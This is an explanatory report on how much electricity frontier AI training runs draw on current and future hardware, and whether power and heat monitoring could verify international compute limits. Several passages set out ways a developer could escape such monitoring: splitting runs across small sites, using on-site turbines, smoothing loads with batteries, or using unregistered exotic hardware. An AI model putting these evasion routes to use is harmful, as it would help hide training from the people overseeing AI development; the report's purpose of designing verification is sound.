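# How much power a frontier AI training run would need if hardware became 10, 100 or 1,000 times more efficient

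## Why power use matters for monitoring AI training

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. For a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its day, it can occupy hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for months. By August 2025 the largest runs drew more than 100 megawatts (MW), according to the research group Epoch AI, about as much as 80,000 American homes. Proposals to monitor AI development rely on this, since a site with the electricity demand of a city is hard to keep secret. Arithmetic can largely show whether the same run would still be noticeable if its hardware used 10, 100 or 1,000 times less energy.

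The idea of monitoring power use comes from work on international agreements. If states agreed to cap the size of training runs, each would want to check that the others were not secretly running larger ones. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposed infrared imaging of suspected sites and monitoring of the power grid, by espionage if necessary. It suggested estimating the computing done from the energy reading, but warned that such a coarse method might catch only large violations.

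Scher and Thiergart (2024) were more doubtful in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They would focus mainly on tracking chips, partly because a state could split a training run among many small sites. A cluster of 5,000 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips needs about 6 MW, which they think is probably too little to reveal a secret site. They add that chips do about 1.6 times more work per watt each year, so the same amount of computing power needs less and less electricity.

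### Heat, whatever the chip

Power is easier to monitor than chips in one respect, because the electricity a data centre uses has to leave as heat. The data centre does no lasting mechanical work, and a finished model stores almost no energy. *Energy and AI* (International Energy Agency, 2025) reports that "effectively all" of the electricity used by computing equipment becomes heat. The electricity that drives the pumps, fans and power converters also becomes heat. A site that draws a constant 10 MW must therefore shed about 10 MW of heat at all times. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) calculates that a facility of this size could fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, where an array of cooling towers would look out of place.

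None of this depends on the chip's design, whereas chip tracking does. The case for tracking is strong at present, because one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, three make the fast memory that AI chips need, and ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. But only 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the count that Koopmanschap and Barten use have a known corporate owner. They expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, but still allow for about a million chips unaccounted for.

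A new type of hardware could open a wider gap in monitoring. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to build controls into AI chips, does not systematically cover optical, quantum or neuromorphic (brain-inspired) machines. A training run on one of these might not appear in any chip registry, but it would still use electricity and give off heat.

Exotic hardware sometimes moves the energy use elsewhere in the building. Superconducting circuits lose very little energy as they switch, but they work only at around 4 kelvin (−269°C). *Beyond Silicon* (2026), a review of unconventional computing hardware, reports that their cooling and support electronics typically draw from tens of watts up to kilowatts, far more than the circuits themselves. Measurements of the whole site would include the power used for cooling. An operator that runs its own gas turbines instead of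 using the grid drops out of the utility's records, but its chips still give off the same heat, and the turbines add more.

Computing always produces a heat signal, but the signal may be small. The heat depends on how much energy a site uses, regardless of how much computing it does with that energy. A chip that needs a tenth of the energy for the same work gives off a tenth of the heat. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the chillers at a 1 MW site look like those on a hospital or a supermarket.

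### The terms and the formula

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in the final training of one model. One FLOP is a single step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. The total includes reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is adjusted based on a score, but excludes earlier experiments, even though companies use many times as much compute on them (Ostrovsky, 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*). FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures a machine's speed.

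Power is the rate at which energy is used. A 10-watt light bulb uses 10 joules of energy every second, or 36,000 joules (10 watt-hours) in an hour. Ostrovsky puts the daily use of an average American household at around 29,000 watt-hours, which is an average power of 1.2 kilowatts (kW). The distinction matters for monitoring because wires, transformers and chillers must be sized for the power a training run draws. If two runs use the same total energy, the one that takes twice as long draws half the power and needs half the equipment.

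A data centre's IT power is the electricity that reaches its computers, including their storage and networking. Its facility power is everything the site draws, including cooling and power conversion. The 99 AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks have 15.7 gigawatts (GW) of IT power capacity and 20.4 GW of facility capacity, a ratio of 1.3. (Average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity.) The ratio varies considerably between sites. According to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, cooling takes about 7% of the electricity at efficient sites run by the largest cloud companies and over 30% at less efficient corporate sites. Facility power is the figure to calculate because it is the one outside observers see.

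Chips do not reach their advertised speed in a real training run. Utilisation is the share of a chip's maximum FLOP/s that the run uses; the rest of the time, the chip is mostly waiting for data. *A Unified Metric Architecture for AI Infrastructure* (2025) notes that low utilisation makes training take longer. Low utilisation also increases the energy used per useful operation, because a chip still draws power while it waits.

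All-in energy per operation is facility power divided by useful FLOP/s, so it includes these losses. A chip with a maximum of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, running at 50% utilisation, does 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. If its share of the site's electricity is 1,000 watts, each useful operation uses 2 picojoules (pJ), or 2 trillionths of a joule. These round numbers are close to those of an H100. Later sections use an all-in energy of 2 pJ per FLOP and a 100-day run as the reference case for their calculations.

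One formula then connects everything:

facility power = training compute × all-in energy per operation ÷ duration

Multiplying a run's compute by the energy per operation gives its total energy in joules, and dividing that by its duration in seconds gives its average power in watts. Suppose a run needs 10²⁵ FLOP, which is small by current standards, and lasts 10 million seconds, or 116 days. At 2 pJ per FLOP, it uses 2 × 10¹³ joules, and its site draws 2 MW on average, about as much as 1,700 American homes. If energy per operation falls tenfold and nothing else changes, the site draws 0.2 MW, about as much as 170 homes.

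| Case | Training compute | All-in energy per FLOP | Duration | Facility power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10²⁵ FLOP | 2 pJ | 10 million s | 2 MW |
| Energy per operation falls tenfold | 10²⁵ FLOP | 0.2 pJ | 10 million s | 0.2 MW |
| Energy falls tenfold, compute rises tenfold | 10²⁶ FLOP | 0.2 pJ | 10 million s | 2 MW |
| Energy falls tenfold, run is ten times shorter | 10²⁵ FLOP | 0.2 pJ | 1 million s | 2 MW |

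Developers can cancel all the power saved by more efficient hardware by training a bigger model or finishing sooner, and so far they have more than done so. Epoch AI found that the compute used in frontier runs grew by a factor of 4 to 5 each year, while leading chips became 40% more efficient and runs became 26% to 50% longer each year. Dividing 4.5 by 1.4 for efficiency and by another 1.4 for duration gives an expected growth in power of about 2.3 times a year, close to the observed 2.2.

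Holding compute fixed is therefore a poor way to forecast what the leading companies will do, but it is the right way to test a rule, because most of the proposed agreements set their limits in FLOP. The outright ceilings that Koopmanschap and Barten collected range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP per training run. A ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP does not change as hardware becomes more efficient, so a run that exceeds it needs less power every year.

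The efficiency multiplier is the factor by which energy per operation falls. In the table it applies to the whole facility, but announcements of new chips usually concern only the arithmetic. According to Ostrovsky, less than half of the power in an AI data centre goes to the chips themselves. If the share were exactly half and nothing else changed, a new chip that used a tenth of the power would bring the site from 100 units of power down to 55, a gain of only 1.8 times. A chip that used no power at all would only halve the total. In practice, cooling would also use less power because the chips would produce less heat, so the real gain would be somewhat larger, but still far below tenfold.

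Much of the writing on monitoring describes sites in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of one H100. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets it at 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on eight-bit numbers. On H100 hardware each unit draws roughly 1 to 1.4 kW, about as much as one American home, which makes it easy to convert between chips and megawatts. Scher and Thiergart allowed 1.3 kW per H100. That conversion is already inaccurate for newer hardware. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has about 1.02 million H100-equivalents on 824 MW of IT power in Epoch AI's records, or 0.8 kW each.

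Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that facilities of 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them, but the satellite evidence behind that figure concerns sites of about 10 MW. If efficiency across the whole facility rose tenfold, a 10 MW site would hold 100,000 H100-equivalents, and 10,000 of them would need only 1 MW. A detection level, the facility power above which a given observer would probably notice a site, is therefore better stated in megawatts than in H100-equivalents.

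### Noticing, identifying and establishing use

To detect a frontier training run from its power use, an observer must notice a large electrical load, identify it as a data centre, and establish that the data centre is training a frontier model. Arguments about monitoring often treat these steps as one, although they require quite different evidence.

The easiest part of monitoring is noticing a large load. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a utility can see a steady load of 10 MW, but many other sites have similar loads, so size alone does not identify one as AI. Smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, large hospitals and cryptocurrency mines all run around the clock. The US government has found 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of more than 10 GW.

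Epoch AI identifies data centres in satellite images by looking for outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation together. This works well for most big sites, but the standard Amazon data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside and can still house tens of thousands of AI chips. Scher and Thiergart think satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other data centres, which accounted for more than 80% of data centre electricity use when they wrote.

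The way the load varies over time might help here. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that AI data centres repeatedly swing by more than 50% of their rated capacity within a second, but Koopmanschap and Barten describe the typical pattern of a computing facility as high and flat. Both can be right, because hourly meter readings would average out the swings. A utility with faster instruments would have better evidence, at least until the operator installs batteries to smooth the load, as many are now doing to help the grid.

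Outsiders find it much harder to tell what a data centre is used for. Epoch AI, which studies these sites full time using permits, company statements and purchased satellite images, names the users of 71 of the 96 data centres in its records, and marks some of those names as likely or speculative. Knowing the user for certain would still not show what the chips are being used for, because the same company may use them for training one month and for serving customers the next. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that AI's electricity was split roughly equally between training, experiments and inference (running finished models).

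In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat finding hidden data centres and checking known ones as separate tasks. For known sites, they propose security features inside the chips, devices that tap the network between chips, sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work. Their scheme uses satellite images only as a supplement.

Once inspectors know of a site, they can still use power readings to set a ceiling on its compute. A facility that drew 2 MW for 10 million seconds can have done at most 10²⁵ FLOP if each took 2 pJ. Wasil and colleagues had this conversion in mind, but its accuracy depends on how well inspectors know the hardware. If the chips inside bring the all-in figure down to 0.2 pJ per FLOP, the same readings would allow a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

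## How much compute a frontier training run uses now

Training compute figures for the frontier models of 2025 and 2026 range from below 10²⁶ FLOP to above 10²⁷. Facility power rises in proportion to training compute, so the choice of figure alone can change the power estimate tenfold. The figures vary partly because companies train models of very different sizes, and partly because most are estimates. Developers disclose a few, and outsiders work out most of the others from partial evidence. For the newest models, outsiders are often guessing.

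### How outsiders reconstruct a run

The best reconstructions start from the size of the model and the amount of data it learned from. Developers cut their training text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter (the adjustable numbers that make up the model): two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. This gives a simple rule:

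training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the training run took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI rates this estimate as high-precision. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those parameters count when estimating their training compute.

If a company keeps these details secret, its hardware may still give the run away:

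training compute = number of chips × maximum FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × duration

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 took 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, based on what Elon Musk and xAI have said publicly about their chips. Its successor, Grok 4, came out in July 2025 and took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Training runs may have stopped growing, or other companies may just disclose less than xAI does.

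For many GPT and Claude models, Epoch AI had neither kind of detail, so it estimated compute from test scores. It plotted scores against compute for models whose compute it knew, then read off the compute that matched the score of the model being estimated. When it checked the method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was 4.6 times the true figure.

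The method also tends to overestimate the training compute of newer models, because developers learn to get better scores from the same compute. Epoch AI did not apply it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because their scores also depend on the compute they use while answering.

Two reasonable estimates of the compute used to train GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, differ by a factor of about three. The lower one, based on test scores, is 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The higher one is based on cost. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) used a figure of around $200 million for GPT-4.5's pre-training, the first and usually longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. It put the cost of training Grok 4 at around $500 million. If both companies paid similar prices for compute, scaling Grok 4's compute by cost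 gives about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP for GPT-4.5.

The article puts GPT-5's training compute below GPT-4.5's but gives no figure. OpenAI had found that more reinforcement learning could replace a lot of pre-training. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on the new kind of post-training (everything after pre-training) gave the same performance as the older methods did with $200 million of pre-training. OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken time and experiments it could not spare while competitors were catching up. Epoch AI expected the drop in training compute to be temporary.

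### What Anthropic disclosed

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that people generally overestimate the compute behind the company's Claude models. Most of those released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and some used far less, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He later confirmed that the figure includes post-training, as backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong.

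This disclosure comes from the developer, but it gives only an upper limit for "most" models and names none of them. Vladimir Nesov, who regularly estimates the size of training runs, pointed out in a reply to backslashN that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. He thinks the statement fits several earlier Opus models better. The statement also covers only released models. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from another Chinese site, 机器之心, Anthropic has three unreleased models, and the newest is well ahead of anything it sells.

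Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, went further the same day in his article *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He suggested that as AI makes research more productive, a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without a single run above 10²⁶ FLOP, even if it made no effort to slow down. This is a forecast, not a description of how Anthropic works now. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use so much of it.

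There is little reason to suspect McCandlish of understating the figure. He said that publishing it hurt Anthropic competitively, and he used it to argue for a legal threshold that would cover more of Anthropic's own models, although looking efficient might appeal to investors. The figure is not a reliable guide to other companies. McCandlish said Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, but he acknowledged that it cannot see their data.

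Guesses for the largest models of 2026, such as Mythos, had been around 10²⁷ FLOP, based mostly on how many chips a company could spare. If Anthropic had used the equivalent of 200,000 H100s for 90 days, at 40% of their maximum speed on eight-bit numbers, the run would have used about 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. These inputs are all uncertain, and nobody outside the company can check them. The disclosure makes such guesses look high but doesn't rule them out.

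| Model | Training compute | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Reconstruction from model size and data |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | 6.4 × 10²⁵ or about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Reconstructions from test scores and from cost |
| GPT-5 (2025) | Less than GPT-4.5 | Reconstruction, ranking only |
| Grok 4 (2025) | About 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Reconstruction |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | Below 10²⁶ FLOP | Disclosure of an upper limit |
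| Largest models of 2026 | Around 10²⁷ FLOP | Guess from chip supply |

### The final run and everything before it

Sources disagree partly because some count only the final run and others count all the research behind it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and about $9 billion in 2025. The $200 million for pre-training GPT-4.5 would be 4% of the 2024 figure. Two accurate estimates could therefore differ by a factor of 25, depending on whether they count all the compute behind a new model or only the final run.

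Most of the difference goes on experiments. Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, said in an interview quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a company wants to be sure it has the right algorithm before it commits to a long and expensive run. This matters for catching a secret project, because one that had stolen or copied a proven recipe could go straight to the final run. One that had to find its own would need the experiments as well, but it could spread them over many small sites and many months, so they need not add to the power of any one facility.

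Even for the final run, it can be unclear which compute to count. Developers often use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's total should include the compute that trained the larger. Nesov suspects that Anthropic used Mythos in a similar way to train a later Opus model. If so, that Opus model's own training could have used less than 10²⁶ FLOP and still have depended on a much larger run. The same problem arises when a company continues training an old model and releases it under a new name. For monitoring, the larger run is the one to look for, since it needs the bigger facility.

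### Operations are not all the same size

The other common confusion is about the precision of the numbers that the chips work on. A computer can store a number in 16 bits or, less precisely, in eight. Eight-bit arithmetic needs simpler circuits, so an H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations a second but only half as many 16-bit operations. Either kind counts as one FLOP. The imaginary run on 200,000 H100s would therefore come to 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP with eight-bit numbers but 6 × 10²⁶ with 16-bit numbers, although the chips, the duration and the electricity bill would be roughly the same.

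Eight-bit arithmetic has a larger speed advantage over 16-bit on newer chips. On Rubin, Nvidia's generation after Blackwell, it is 4.4 times as fast, according to Nesov. A FLOP count is therefore a poor guide to power unless the precision is also given, and as far as Nesov can tell, Anthropic's statement doesn't specify it.

He had guessed that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with 3 × 10²⁶ eight-bit operations on about 50,000 H100s. After the disclosure, he thought it had more likely used 16-bit numbers and about 25,000 H100s. With half as many chips, each running at half the speed, the total would fall to a quarter, or 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which fits McCandlish's limit. The power would only halve, in line with the number of chips, so assuming that it fell fourfold with the FLOP would underestimate it by a factor of two.

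The reference case of 2 pJ per FLOP is based on an H100's 16-bit speed, so the calculations below count 16-bit operations. A run with the same number of 8-bit operations would need about half the energy on an H100.

### Larger runs and better algorithms

Epoch AI's latest estimate is that the compute used in the largest language model training runs grows about fivefold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. Compute for the best-performing models has grown much more slowly. GPT-4, from March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI found that two and a half years later, most of the leading models had used less than three times as much, while fivefold annual growth would have meant 56 times as much. Some of the biggest runs produced models that were not especially good, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which did not clearly beat smaller rivals. Anthropic's disclosure fits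 this pattern, since 10²⁶ FLOP is still less than five times the compute of GPT-4.

Better algorithms and data explain how the leading models could improve so much without using much more compute. The size of this effect is hard to measure because companies change everything at once. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured the effects of data and model design separately. They took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on different combinations, and compared the results on ten fairly easy tests. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Multiplied together, these give a factor of about 44 over six years, or 1.9 per year.

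Their runs used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, a ten-millionth of 10²⁶, so the figure could be too low for the frontier, because some improvements help large runs much more than small ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the hypothetical example of an algorithm that cuts compute by a factor of two at 10¹⁵ FLOP and by a factor of 1,000 at 10²⁵. It cites research finding that a handful of such algorithms account for most of the measured progress in pre-training. An average yearly rate from small experiments would miss much of their effect.

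Progress also seems to have sped up in 2026. Pre-training loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. OpenAI recently published this figure for 13 of its models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that it has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Either larger runs or better methods could produce such a drop, so the curve does not give a rate of algorithmic progress. Radar Digital reports in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) that scores on capability tests have not accelerated as much.

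On Anthropic's own curve, Opus 5.5, from September, has a lower loss than Fable 5, from June, although Fable is the company's larger class of model. Nesov takes this as a sign of new methods that have the same effect as using about three times as much compute.

Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, reported in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it had matched the pre-trained version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open model, with about one-fiftieth of the compute. The run cost around $500,000. The saving was 127-fold on mathematical reasoning. These comparisons cover only the prediction of text, before any reinforcement learning, and they are with open models, which may be less efficient than models trained with the best secret methods. The 50-fold saving reflects how much training methods differ at one time, so it is little help in estimating how fast efficiency improves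 each year.

A reasonable working estimate is that the compute needed to train a given model falls by a factor of two to three a year. The lower end is close to what Patel and Han measured and the upper end to Nesov's guess for 2026, though the true rate at the frontier could be higher. At that pace, a model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today would take 10²⁶ in two to three years. On unchanged hardware, its developer would need a tenth of the power, the same saving that chips ten times as efficient would provide.

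backslashN thinks this is very bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring compute. Plan A, one such proposal, would make new algorithms public on the assumption that inspectors were watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. If the algorithms are good enough, clusters that nobody is watching become dangerous too. Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. Suppose that Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that the new methods save a factor of three. Reproducing it would still take 10²⁶ FLOP, and matching its successors would take more. His reply is persuasive for the next year or so, but it gets weaker with each further saving.

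### Legal thresholds and the three runs

Lawmakers have so far set their thresholds in FLOP. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold of 10²⁶. Training above these thresholds is legal but brings safety duties. Some researchers propose international caps that would make larger runs illegal.

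McCandlish warned that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP on its own can miss very capable models. Anthropic called that threshold a starting point when it supported SB 53, and has recommended 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers since June 2026, according to IT之家. A lower threshold would cover more models, but outsiders would still struggle to tell which ones had crossed it. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models it believed were trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and another 22 it thought were below that level but could not confidently rule out.

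No single figure can stand for a frontier run when the evidence is this uneven. The calculations from here on use three:

| Training compute | What it represents | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | The upper limit for most Claude models of 2026, and the threshold in California and New York | Disclosure by the developer |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Grok 4, the largest known run | Reconstruction by Epoch AI |
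| 10²⁷ FLOP | The largest models of 2026 | Guess from chip supply |

The smallest of the three runs matters most to a monitor who wants to catch every frontier model, because it is the hardest to notice and some frontier models need even less compute. The largest is closer to what a company might do if it had no reason to economise. Anthropic has postponed its next big pre-training run until January 2027, and Nesov guesses that it will use 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. For runs of other sizes, power scales in proportion to compute, so a run at the European threshold needs a tenth of the power of the 10²⁶ run.

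## The power such a run draws on today's hardware

On recent Nvidia hardware, a 100-day training run draws about 23 MW if it uses 10²⁶ FLOP and about 231 MW if it uses 10²⁷ FLOP. The formula's other two inputs are the length of the run and the all-in energy per operation. The energy per operation is harder to determine because it depends on the building and the training software as well as the chip.

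### Energy per operation on an H100

Nvidia lists the H100's maximum 16-bit speed as 1,979 × 10¹² FLOP/s, but that figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that lets the chip skip half of the multiplications when enough of the model's numbers are zero. Without sparsity, the maximum is half as high, according to *H100*, a guide to the chip from Tübingen ML Cloud, a university computing centre. To the best of Epoch AI's knowledge, most frontier training runs do not use sparsity, so the relevant maximum is 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s, or roughly 10¹⁵.

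*Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by the Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI, puts the utilisation of most large runs at 30–40%, with no clear trend over time. Engineers find ways to keep chips busier, but bigger clusters lose more time to memory and communication. At 40% utilisation, an H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

An H100 chip draws up to 700 W. A standard server with eight of them draws up to 10.2 kW, or 1,275 W per chip, because it also contains ordinary processors, memory, fans and network cards. Rounding up to 1,300 W allows almost nothing for the switches that connect the servers, and Epoch AI's model adds about 14% for such equipment. But servers rarely draw their maximum, and Epoch AI puts their average during training at around three-quarters of the peak. So 1,300 W per chip is a little below what a cluster draws at full power and a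 little above its average.

Few public measurements of this power exist. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training Energy* (2025) uses readings from Brookhaven National Laboratory, which logged the power of a single eight-chip server while it trained models, sat idle and ran a stress test. Frontier runs connect thousands of servers, so the study adds data from multi-server runs by the company Sustainable Metal Cloud. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, uses the Brookhaven readings to estimate that an idle AI server draws 20% of its rated power.

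Cooling and power conversion come on top. Google's data centres averaged an overhead of only 9% in 2025, and Smith and colleagues estimate 14.5% for American AI facilities in 2024. Those are averages over a year, and cooling works hardest on hot days. For peak operation, Epoch AI assumes 20% at sites run by the largest cloud companies and 40% elsewhere, unless it has better evidence. With an overhead of 20%, each H100 accounts for 1,560 W of facility power:

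1,300 W × 1.2 ÷ (10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.4) = 3.9 pJ per FLOP

EPRI's figure for large H100 clusters is close to this, at around 1,500 W per chip. It matches xAI's first Colossus data centre in Memphis, which had 100,000 H100s and a peak capacity of about 150 MW.

The result is nearly double the 2 pJ of the round-number example in the introduction, which assumed a better-used chip on less power.

### Blackwell racks

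Blackwell, the generation after the H100, lowers the figure to about 2 pJ. Nvidia sells it mainly in racks such as the GB200 NVL72, a liquid-cooled cabinet that holds 72 Blackwell chips and 36 ordinary processors. Nvidia rates the rack at 360 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit FLOP/s, or 5 × 10¹⁵ per chip, again with sparsity. *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72*, a data sheet from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, lists 2.5 × 10¹⁵ per chip without sparsity.

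SemiAnalysis gives the chip's own power as 1,200 W. With its share of the processors, network cards and cooling, that rises to 1,870 W, so a full rack accounts for about 135 kW. At the same 40% utilisation:

1,870 W ÷ (2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.4) = 1.9 pJ per FLOP

Only part of this improvement comes from the chip. Going by maximum speed and rated power, a GB200 chip does about 1.5 times as much 16-bit work per watt as an H100. The rest comes from the overheads, which add 56% to the chip's power in SemiAnalysis's figure but 123% in the H100 calculation.

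Epoch AI uses much higher overheads for the same racks. It multiplies the chip's power by 1.53 for the rest of the server, by 1.14 for other computing equipment and by 1.4 for cooling and power conversion. The combined factor is 2.44, so about 41% of the power entering the building reaches the AI chips. Including these overheads, each chip needs 2,930 W and each operation takes 2.9 pJ.

The gap is smaller than it looks because Epoch AI's figure is for a site running at peak power. If the cooling overhead is 20% and the average draw is three-quarters of the peak, the same method gives 1,880 W per chip, almost exactly SemiAnalysis's number. About 1.9 pJ is a fair estimate of what a well-run site consumes, although its wiring and chillers must be able to handle more.

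Nvidia advertises a much bigger gain, 25 times the energy efficiency of the H100. EPRI points out that such figures apply to particular inference workloads, and recommends comparing maximum speeds for large training runs. By that measure, it found that the B200, a related Blackwell chip, was 62% more efficient than the H100.

### Eight-bit arithmetic and the newest chips

Both chips work twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so if power and utilisation stay the same, the energy per operation halves to 2.0 pJ on an H100 and 0.94 pJ on a GB200.

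In August 2025, EPRI wrote that most recent models had used 16-bit training but that a switch to 8-bit was likely soon. DeepSeek and Nvidia had already trained models at least partly in 8-bit. Epoch AI's *Methodology* now says that, as far as Epoch knows, most frontier runs use 8-bit numbers. But developers may not get the full doubling. DeepSeek used a mix of 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, and EPRI warns that lower precision could make training less effective or reduce utilisation.

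The GB300, an upgraded Blackwell chip, saves no further energy in this kind of training. According to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, its 16-bit and 8-bit speeds are the same as the GB200's, but its rated power rises from 1,200 W to 1,400 W. If the rest of the system's power rises in proportion, 16-bit training takes about 2.2 pJ per FLOP, slightly more than on the GB200. Nvidia instead improved the memory and 4-bit arithmetic, which it promotes mainly for running finished models.

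| Chip and precision | Maximum speed without sparsity | Facility power per chip | All-in energy at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 0.99 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 1,560 W | 3.9 pJ per FLOP |
| H100, 8-bit | 1.98 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 1,560 W | 2.0 pJ per FLOP |
| GB200, 16-bit | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 1,870 W | 1.9 pJ per FLOP |
| GB200, 8-bit | 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 1,870 W | 0.94 pJ per FLOP |
| GB300, 16-bit | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | About 2,180 W | 2.2 pJ per FLOP |

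The reference case of 2 pJ therefore describes 16-bit training on Blackwell racks or 8-bit training on H100s. It is roughly half the figure for 16-bit training on H100s and double that for 8-bit training on a GB200. If utilisation fell to 30%, 16-bit training on a GB200 would take 2.5 pJ.

### How long a run lasts

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B in 90 days. OpenAI reportedly spent 90 to 100 days training GPT-4, and xAI may have spent about 120 days training Grok 3. Among recent large models with a disclosed training duration, EPRI found that Falcon-180B took the longest, at 180 days.

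The length of training runs grew about 1.4-fold a year across the 38 frontier language models that Epoch AI examined. This growth cannot go on for long, because chips and algorithms keep improving. A company that starts later with better ones can finish at the same time as a rival's very long run and have the better model. Epoch AI estimates that runs stop being worth extending at around nine months, with a 90% confidence interval of roughly six to 14 months. Frontier runs would reach nine months in about 2027 if the trend continued. EPRI expects competition to slow the growth before then, to 10–20% a year.

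One hundred days is a reasonable standard length, though it may be short for the largest runs of 2026.

### Power and energy in the reference case

At 2 pJ per FLOP, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses 2 × 10¹⁴ joules, or 56 gigawatt-hours (GWh). Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the run draws an average of 23 MW, about as much as 19,000 American homes. The other power columns show how much this figure changes with different chips and precision.

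| Training compute | Energy, reference case | Facility power, reference case | Facility power, H100s at 16-bit | Facility power, GB200s at 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 56 GWh | 23 MW | 45 MW | 11 MW |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 278 GWh | 116 MW | 226 MW | 54 MW |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 556 GWh | 231 MW | 451 MW | 109 MW |

For a run of a given compute and length, the choice of chip and precision changes the power it draws by a factor of four, which is less than the tenfold uncertainty about compute.

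The smallest run, at 10²⁶ FLOP, would need about 11,600 GB200 chips to finish in 100 days at 40% utilisation. These would fit in some 160 racks. With H100s, the run would need about 29,000 chips.

### Checking the method against real runs

EPRI estimated in August 2025 that frontier training runs consumed 100–150 MW each. The reference case gives 116 MW for a run the size of Grok 4, which is within that range.

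A closer comparison is Epoch AI's estimate of the energy used to train Grok 4 itself. Epoch AI starts from 246 million H100-hours (the number of chips times the hours they ran) and multiplies by 700 W per chip, 2.03 for other computing equipment, 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, and 0.75 to convert peak power to average power. The result is 310 GWh, or 2.2 pJ per FLOP for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The reference case is only 10% lower.

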